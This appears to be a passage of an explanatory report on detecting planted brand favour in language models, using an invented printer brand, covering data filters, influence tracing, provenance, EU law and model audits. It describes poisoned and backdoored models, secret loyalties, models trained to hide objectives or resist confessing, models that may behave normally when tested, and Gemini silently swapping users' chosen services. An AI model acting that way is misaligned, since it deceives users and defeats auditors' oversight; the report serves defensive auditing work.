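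Simpler outlier tests have the same problem. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* describes a filter that looks for text to which a language model assigns a low probability. When allowed to wrongly flag up to 5% of clean examples, it caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in the tests where the trigger was a subject. A second filter looked for examples that a partly trained model still predicted badly, but the model predicted the poisoned examples better than the clean ones. Removing the best-predicted examples would have worked here, but developers would have had little reason to try it, since models also predict a lot of ordinary text well.

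### A language model as reviewer

A developer can also ask a language model to read each document and flag suspicious ones. The model can judge meaning, but the published results are mixed. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three outlier detectors and a language-model reviewer on examples planted to make a model reveal private data. Most versions of these filters found no poisoned examples. The reviewer assessed whether each example was safe, relevant and respectful of privacy, and the planted examples looked like ordinary ones.

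Zhang and colleagues asked six language models to find false facts and broken code in the output of Poison Fountain, the tool that feeds deliberate errors to crawlers. The models' agreement with human reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reviewers' agreement with one another was 0.92. Bias towards a brand is probably harder to judge than a false fact, because an honest customer could have written the same recommendation.

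A reviewer that reads one document at a time can't notice that 250 documents make the same three points about Ostrel. It would probably do better if it read 50 documents about one brand at once. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, reading a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would cost $1.5 million, so cost isn't the main obstacle for a large developer.

Draganov and colleagues confirmed that reviewing data with a language model and comparing word frequencies can stop ordinary poisoning, but some planted preferences survived every data filter they tried. A developer therefore can't assume a dataset is clean just because it passed the filters.

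### One poisoned document in 200

As with fake accounts on a review site, even an excellent filter produces mostly false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose a filter catches all 250 planted documents in a dataset of a million but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag about 50,000 clean documents, and only about one flagged document in 200 will be poisoned. One person reading a document a minute would need about five months of full-time work to check them all. A filter with the same false alarm rate that caught only 2.8% of the poison would find seven planted documents, or about one in every 7,000 flagged.

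Checking fewer documents changes this dramatically, provided they still include the planted ones. In this table, the filter is equally accurate in every row, and all the planted documents come from sites where anyone can post:

| What the developer checks | Documents | Innocent documents flagged | Share of flagged documents that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 1,000,000 | 49,988 | 0.5% |
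| Sites where anyone can post | 200,000 | 9,988 | 2.4% |
| Documents about home printers | 5,000 | 238 | 51% |
| Documents that mention Ostrel | 350 | 5 | 98% |

The last two rows assume that the developer already suspects someone of promoting a printer. Without a suspect, the developer can run the filter on the whole corpus and count the flags for each brand. Suppose the corpus mentions 2,000 brands, each in about 100 honest documents. The filter will wrongly flag about five documents for a typical brand, and chance would rarely produce more than 15 flags for any of the 2,000, while Ostrel will have about 255.

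False alarms would cluster by brand too, because a filter sensitive to enthusiastic language would flag many documents about any brand with devoted customers. Grouping flags by brand also helps less against a seller who plants only ten documents or promotes many brands at once.

A developer could delete everything the filter flags, since losing 5% of a web corpus may not matter much. But if the filter looks for product praise, this would also delete a lot of honest opinion about products, as removing all comments would.

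### Tracing an answer back to its source

A developer who has already trained a model can start from a suspicious answer and look for the training examples behind it. The surest test is to remove an example, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes, but nobody can afford to do this for millions of examples. An *influence function* estimates the result without retraining:

influence = (gradient for the answer) · H⁻¹ × (gradient for the training example)

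A gradient measures how the model's loss on a piece of text changes when each parameter changes slightly. If the gradients for a training example and for the model's answer point the same way, training on the example also made the answer more likely. H, the Hessian, measures how strongly the rest of the training data constrains each parameter.

Suppose a model has two parameters. The gradient is (2, 1) for "Ostrel jams less", (3, 0) for training example A, and (0, 3) for training example B. Without H, A scores 6 and B scores 3. If the other data constrain the first parameter ten times as strongly as the second, including H reduces A's score to 0.6 and leaves B's at 3, so B becomes the more influential example.

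Computing H exactly is impossible for a large model, so researchers use approximations. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them. The researchers trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They checked what share of the ten most influential sentences were of the kind they had removed. The share was up to 86% for the easiest grammatical pattern, but at most 35% for facts.

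For facts, most of the top-ranked sentences for the model trained on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris but not France. An investigator asking why a model prefers Ostrel to Venning might therefore get sentences that merely mention one of the companies. A keyword search did even worse on facts in this test, although for one grammatical pattern all ten of its top-ranked sentences were relevant.

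The method Sindlinger and colleagues used for these figures is well suited to brand comparisons. They measured each training sentence's influence on a correct statement and subtracted its influence on an almost identical wrong one. An investigator could do the same with "Ostrel printers jam less often than Venning printers" and the version with the names swapped. The subtraction should cancel much of the influence of sentences that are just about printers. Repeating all the experiments, including training the models, would take about 730 hours on one graphics processor.

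Tracing can be much more accurate in fine-tuning data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, compare examples by combining a model's internal representation of the request with a gradient that shows how the representation should change to produce the answer. In one test they added 100 examples that replaced Canada with Korea to 900 clean ones, then traced the resulting false answers. This table shows what share of the top-ranked examples were poisoned:

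| Model | Influence function, top 10 | Influence function, top 100 | New method, top 10 | New method, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60% | 28% | 97% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90% | 39% | 96% | 92% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63% | 33% | 90% | 88% |

Picking examples at random would score 10%. In another test on 5,000 examples, the new method took 22 minutes with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 20 hours for the influence function. However, the poisoned examples all contained the same obvious error. The method looks for examples that resemble the bad answer, so for Ostrel it would probably return honest praise along with planted praise.

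For pre-training data, searching for matching text is much faster than Li and colleagues' method. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an answer with all the data used to train an open model, which comprises 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. It finds the longest passages that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the rarest and shows up to ten documents containing each. The developers sorted every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the tool can look up a passage like a word in a dictionary. A typical answer takes 4.5 seconds on a machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage. If the time for Li and colleagues' method grew in proportion to the number of examples, it would take about 27 years to process the same documents on the hardware they used.

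OLMoTrace is less useful when a model expresses a learned opinion in new words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a program broke the matches. For passages longer than 15 tokens, the tool ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did. Output that calls Ostrel "the dependable choice" may likewise match none of the 250 documents that trained the model to favour it.

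Liu and colleagues also warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer. The best use of either kind of tracing is probably to list suspect data. The developer can then retrain without that data and compare the new model with the original. This is practical for fine-tuning but takes a great deal of compute for pre-training.

### Records of where data came from

All these methods work better if the developer has a provenance record showing who supplied each document and when, rather than the text alone. If 30 suspicious documents about Ostrel came from accounts opened in the same week, the developer can use the record to look up everything else those accounts contributed.

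Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) argues that AI companies should keep a record of all their training data that nobody can secretly alter. They could use the record to filter data before training and to guide tests of the finished model. The note, which its author describes as rough, is mainly about a much worse danger, that an attacker could make powerful AI systems secretly loyal to one person. The argument applies to brands too, because a developer can filter only the data it knows about, and an employee who adds an unrecorded file avoids every check.

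Forethought suggests that companies take particular care with data that models generate during training, and use them only after tracing and checking their origin. A perfect record of origin can show that a review came from a certain website on a certain day and that nobody has changed it since, but it can't show that Ostrel paid the reviewer.

### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which mentions data poisoning by name, requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data. Article 10 requires them to manage their data properly, including tracking its origin and examining it for biases that could harm people's safety or rights. Their technical documentation must describe where the data came from and how they cleaned it.

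These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus has delayed them. The law firm Cooley reports that it took effect on 27 July 2026. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk AI built into products, it is 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

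Even then, the rules will cover only some planted favour. A hiring tool poisoned to favour graduates of one university would generally count as high-risk, but a chatbot that recommends printers would not, however many people followed its advice.

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, including publishing a summary of their training content. The trade publication ComplexDiscovery reports that the delay didn't change the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026, when the EU's AI Office was due to gain its full enforcement role. The summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic describe broad sources, such as web crawls and user data, but don't include the record of individual documents that an outsider would need to trace a preference for Ostrel.

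## Testing a finished model for undisclosed favour

A journalist or rival printer maker who suspects that a chatbot favours Ostrel has to work from the chatbot's answers, because developers of commercial models publish only broad summaries of their training data.

### Asking the question both ways

A tester can swap the order of two specification sheets as well as the brand names on them. The pattern of answers to the four versions separates habits that would look alike in a single answer:

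| Brand listed first | Brand on the better sheet | Chatbot that picks the first item | Chatbot that picks the better sheet | Chatbot that prefers Ostrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrel | Ostrel | Ostrel | Ostrel | Ostrel |
| Ostrel | Venning | Ostrel | Venning | Ostrel |
| Venning | Ostrel | Venning | Ostrel | Ostrel |
| Venning | Venning | Venning | Venning | Ostrel |

Real models mix these habits, so she needs many such questions. Models with the same score can also respond differently when the names are swapped. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) asked models to judge between pairs of countries. In one set of tests, in French and with instructions to answer as a Chinese patriot, both GPT-4o-mini and the Russian model GigaChat-Max chose China over Britain every time. When the researchers swapped the countries' names, GPT-4o-mini's answers split 53% to 47%, while GigaChat-Max's stayed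 lopsided at 84% to 11%.

The tester can measure how strong a preference is by making Venning's printer gradually cheaper until the chatbot recommends it half the time. In Chu and Hou's experiments, the famous brand always won when the products were identical. An unknown rival was recommended equally often once it had a 7.3% discount or 1.6 times as many reviews. The famous name was therefore mostly a tie-breaker, though a stronger one in some models than in others. With the smallest advantage in star rating tested, the unknown brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini but only 22% with Claude Sonnet.

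A tester should also vary the wording of her questions. *Cultural Encoding in Large Language Models* (2026) put 1,909 English questions to Chinese and international models. The international models mentioned brands in 45% of answers to questions about the "best tools" and 73% of answers to informational questions.

### How many answers it takes

Suppose the tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when two models are really the same, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. If Ostrel wins a share p₁ of comparisons with one model and p₂ with the other, she needs

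comparisons per model = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². A difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to pass the 5% test, and the extra 0.84 gives a real difference an 80% chance of passing.

In Graf and colleagues' largest model, the heaviest poisoning raised the planted company's score from 52.5% to 71.5% before fine-tuning. Detecting a shift that large takes about 100 comparisons per model. After fine-tuning, the lightest poisoning left a shift from 51.3% to 53.6%, which takes about 7,400 comparisons per model to detect. With half as many, the tester would miss it about half the time.

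These have to be independent comparisons. Since chatbots' answers vary, it makes sense to ask each question several times, but repeated answers to one question tend to agree. Their value is roughly

number of answers / (1 + (repeats per question − 1) × correlation between repeats)

If the tester asks 74 questions 100 times each, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.3, her 7,400 answers give about as much information as 240 independent ones. More repeats could never raise that number above 247, so she would do better to write new questions.

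An investigator without a particular suspect might test 1,000 pairs of brands. Even if the two models were identical, the 5% test would flag about 50 pairs by chance. She could require much stronger evidence for each pair by dividing the 5% threshold by 1,000, but this triples the number of comparisons needed, to about 300 for the large shift and 22,600 for the small one. Retesting only the flagged pairs with new questions takes fewer comparisons and would leave two or three of the 50 false alarms.

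### Finding something to compare with

So far the tester has had a clean baseline, which an outsider usually lacks. Without one, she can show that a model favours Ostrel, but not how much of the preference is due to poison. Correcting for chance doesn't solve this, because most of the 1,000 pairs probably have a real lean one way or the other.

One option is to compare the model with an earlier version of itself. If Ostrel's score rises from 54% to 71% between versions, while the scores of twenty other printer makers move by three points at most, something specific to Ostrel must have changed. The cause could be poisoned data or the launch of an excellent printer. The comparison also misses any preference the earlier version already had.

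The tester can also compare the model with other developers' models. In *Cultural Encoding in Large Language Models*, Chinese models mentioned Chinese brands in 97% of answers and international models in 31%. This 66-point gap compares with 9 points for Western brands, so the Chinese models' general tendency to name more brands explains little of the difference. But the comparison doesn't show which group's answers were fairer. Comparing models would also be a poor way to find text planted on the open web, since several developers may have trained on the same pages.

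A tester can also state in advance what an unbiased answer would be. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) compares each model's ranking of countries with a reference ranking. In one set of seven comparisons, three of the four models placed the United States above its reference rank every time, and the fourth did so six times. People may dispute the reference ranking, but they can see what it is. For printers, a tester might base the reference ranking on jam rates measured by an independent laboratory.

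A tester who doesn't know what to look for can have a language model read two models' answers and describe the differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tried this on models with known modifications. In one test, the method revealed that the modified model's answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68. But comparing answers can't reveal a difference that never appears in them, and in another test both this method and a more elaborate one missed that the modified model assumed its user was a woman.

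### Favour that nobody is known to have planted

Tests like these have found strong preferences in models with no known poisoning. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) studied which companies' services seven models used when writing computer programs. The requests covered 30 areas, such as cloud hosting and speech recognition, and the researchers repeated each request for a new program 20 times.

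They measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 if a model uses every provider equally often and approaches 1 if it nearly always uses the same one. For example, if a model used one provider in 91 of 100 programs and nine others in one program each, the index would be 0.81. The median in their tests was 0.80.

A high index may only reflect a concentrated market, so the researchers also looked at market shares. In cloud hosting, Amazon had 32% of the market and Microsoft's Azure had 23%. The models used Amazon in more than 30% of their cloud-hosting programs but Azure in only 2%. Market share is an imperfect standard, however, because the requests were for "open-source services" and a company's sales are a poor guide to how much example code programmers publish for its products.

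When asked to debug, translate or extend existing code, the models also replaced the service the user had already chosen with another provider's in 2% of answers. One of the researchers had seen Gemini replace a free speech recognition tool with a paid Google service while fixing a bug. In a small user study, 87% of participants didn't notice such a change. On a set of requests that included many known to trigger replacements, telling the models to keep the original service cut the replacement rate by about 20 percentage points.

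Gemini may favour Google because a lot of published code uses Google's services, rather than because Google trained it to promote them. Meta's Llama also chose Google over Amazon more often than not in the areas where both compete, and DeepSeek's model used Google in 98.6% of its speech recognition programs, though neither developer has an obvious reason to promote Google. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues couldn't check whether published code explains the preference because they had no access to the training data.

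Models may also favour a whole country's companies. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that Gemini and GPT models favoured American entities with odds ratios close to or above 7. An odds ratio of 7 turns an even chance into 87.5%. DeepSeek favoured them less, but all the models favoured American makers even for electric vehicles, where Asian companies lead. The paper suggests the main cause is the large share of English-language, American text in the training data, which would make this ordinary favour rather than the result of poisoning.

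### One preference, several possible causes

A model's preference for its own developer looks more suspicious, but even that can have an unexpected cause. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two AI models' names after each. On the public ChatGPT website, GPT-4o nearly always put its own name beside the pleasant words and its rival's beside the unpleasant ones. The researchers then repeated the test through the interface OpenAI provides for programmers, where they could control what the model was told about itself:

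| How the researchers tested GPT-4o | Answers favouring GPT over Claude | Answers favouring GPT over Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Public website | 90% | 98% |
| Programmers' interface, no identity given | 51% | 53% |
| Same interface, "you are ChatGPT" | 91% | 94% |
| Same interface, "you are" the rival model | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The model favoured whatever identity its instructions gave it. The effect still appeared in some tests where Lehr and colleagues used an invented rival called Kingo, which the models can't have learned anything about. Someone who had tested only the website might have accused OpenAI of training GPT-4o to praise itself, and testing only the programmers' interface would have revealed nothing. An audit should therefore test the product that customers use, including its standing instructions.

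Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, raised similar questions about Musk's own opinions. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) asked the model who it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and requested a one-word answer. Grok first searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, then answered "Israel". For another user, it searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked who "one" should support, Grok gave a long answer with a table comparing both sides.

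Users could see these searches, which revealed far more than a count of one-word answers would have. But the searches didn't show why Grok looked for Musk's views. Its system prompt, which it readily repeated, contained no instruction to do so. Willison guessed that Grok did it because it could identify xAI as its builder and Musk as xAI's owner.

xAI later gave much the same explanation. It also said that the behaviour was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025), and added a line to the prompt telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. If the explanation is right, nobody planted the preference. It fits the evidence well, but deliberate training could have produced the same searches, and outsiders had no way to rule that out.

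### Secret loyalties

A model deliberately and secretly trained to serve one person's interests would have a *secret loyalty*. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a model with a secret loyalty as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The paper calls this actor the *principal* and gives a hostile state and an executive at an AI company as examples. If a developer publishes an instruction to favour someone in its rules for the model, the loyalty is open, and customers and regulators can at least object to it.

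Secret loyalty is the extreme form of planted favour. A chatbot with a planted preference for Ostrel recommends its printers, while one secretly loyal to Ostrel's chief executive might also play down a safety recall or do slightly worse work for employees of Venning.

Kwon and colleagues argue that defenders have somewhere to start because a secret loyalty serves a specific principal. Accidental flaws in a model's goals could take almost any form, but few people have both the means to create a secret loyalty and much to gain from it. An auditor might list 25 heads of government and AI executives, or 2,000 people if she included technical staff at AI companies. She could write 300 scenarios in which each person's interests are at stake, and repeat each scenario with a comparable person as a control. Software could collect the resulting 15,000 answers for the short list, or 1.2 million for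 the long one, without much difficulty.

The list only helps if the right name is on it, and a principal could hide behind a front company or a political movement. The auditor also has to think of the situations in which the loyalty would matter, and a capable model may recognise a test and behave normally. Experiments with deliberately compromised models have shown that audits based only on a model's answers can miss narrow loyalties. Differences in how a model treats a principal and the control would also be hard to interpret, because no two politicians have the same reputation. Checking 25 powerful people still seems worth the modest effort, but the argument doesn't apply to commerce, where millions of companies would want the model to recommend them.

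### Auditors with inside access

An auditor with access to the training data or the model's internals doesn't have to start by guessing who benefits. In 2025 Marks and colleagues tested how much such access helps with an *auditing game*. They trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to find the objective. The model had learned 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, such as that they give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and its objective was to exploit these supposed preferences.

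According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the three teams that succeeded relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the fourth team, which didn't have the data, failed. One failure is weak evidence, but it makes sense that reading the data would help.

Later work suggests that an auditor can get some of the same clues from the model itself. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that a suspect model and a reference model give to each possible next token, and lists the tokens whose scores differ most. For a model trained on the 52 claims, the list included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that featured in another claim. When the input was Spanish text, the list included words for colours, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish. If someone had planted a preference for Ostrel, its name might appear on such a list.

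A larger comparison gave less encouraging results for tools that examine a model's internals. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them. These included subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

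The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second language model to write many varied pieces of text for the model being tested to continue. This tool did not examine the tested model's internals. Tools that did raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on those with the strongest training against confessing.

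Detecting the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers depended heavily on the tool. The investigator rarely found it in conversation, and no tool for examining the model's internals helped. When another tool made the suspect model write the user's side of a conversation, the model wrote users who claimed to work for Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and identified the favouritism in 29 of 32 attempts on two of the models.

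These results may underestimate what good auditors could do. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and it often used its tools badly. In two thirds of the runs where it could make the suspect model continue a plain text, it never did.

*Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for a real brand. The researchers planted a preference for Fanta in a small Llama model and had an AI auditor interview it 30 times without telling the auditor what to look for. The auditor identified the preference in 33% of the interviews. The researchers then took the original model and trained a tiny add-on to imitate the altered model's output probabilities on 5,000 unrelated requests. The add-on was too small to copy everything that had changed, so it mainly picked up the most consistent change. With the add-on attached, the original model expressed the preference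 much more openly than the altered model had, and the auditor found it in all 30 interviews.

Larger add-ons also learned the preference, but they copied the suspect model's normal behaviour on other subjects too, and detection reached only 47%. Repeating the weaker audit wouldn't be a good substitute. An auditor with a 33% success rate would find the preference at least once in five interviews about 87% of the time, but other interviews might produce wrong guesses, and nobody would know which guess to believe.

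The method worked less well on a Qwen model, where detection of the Fanta preference rose from 8% to 47%. The method also requires the suspect model's output probabilities and a copy of the model it came from, which customers of a commercial chatbot rarely have. Talaei and colleagues warn that data poisoning may change a model in a more scattered way than their technique did, which would make the preference harder to amplify.

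Examining a model's internal activity can sometimes reveal the name of the brand it favours. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes an audit of two models that secretly promoted an invented dessert, Lunaria Mousse. The researchers split each model's internal activity into separate features and ranked them by comparing conversations that triggered the promotion with others that didn't. In every run, the top-ranked feature corresponded to the planted promotion, and some of the text that activated it most strongly named the dessert. However, this ranking depended on already knowing which conversations triggered the promotion.

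Tools trained to interpret a model's internals can also develop faults. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. When such a tool was trained on the model under investigation, and that model had learned to conceal a word such as "moon", the tool could fail to detect the same word.

Many of these methods compare a suspect model with the base model it was trained from. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), for example, turns the difference between the two into a ranked list of words, and its test cases include a model with a planted negative view of one person. Such a comparison can find only what someone added after the base model was finished. If Ostrel's comments got into the pre-training data, the base model has the same preference, and the comparison won't show it.
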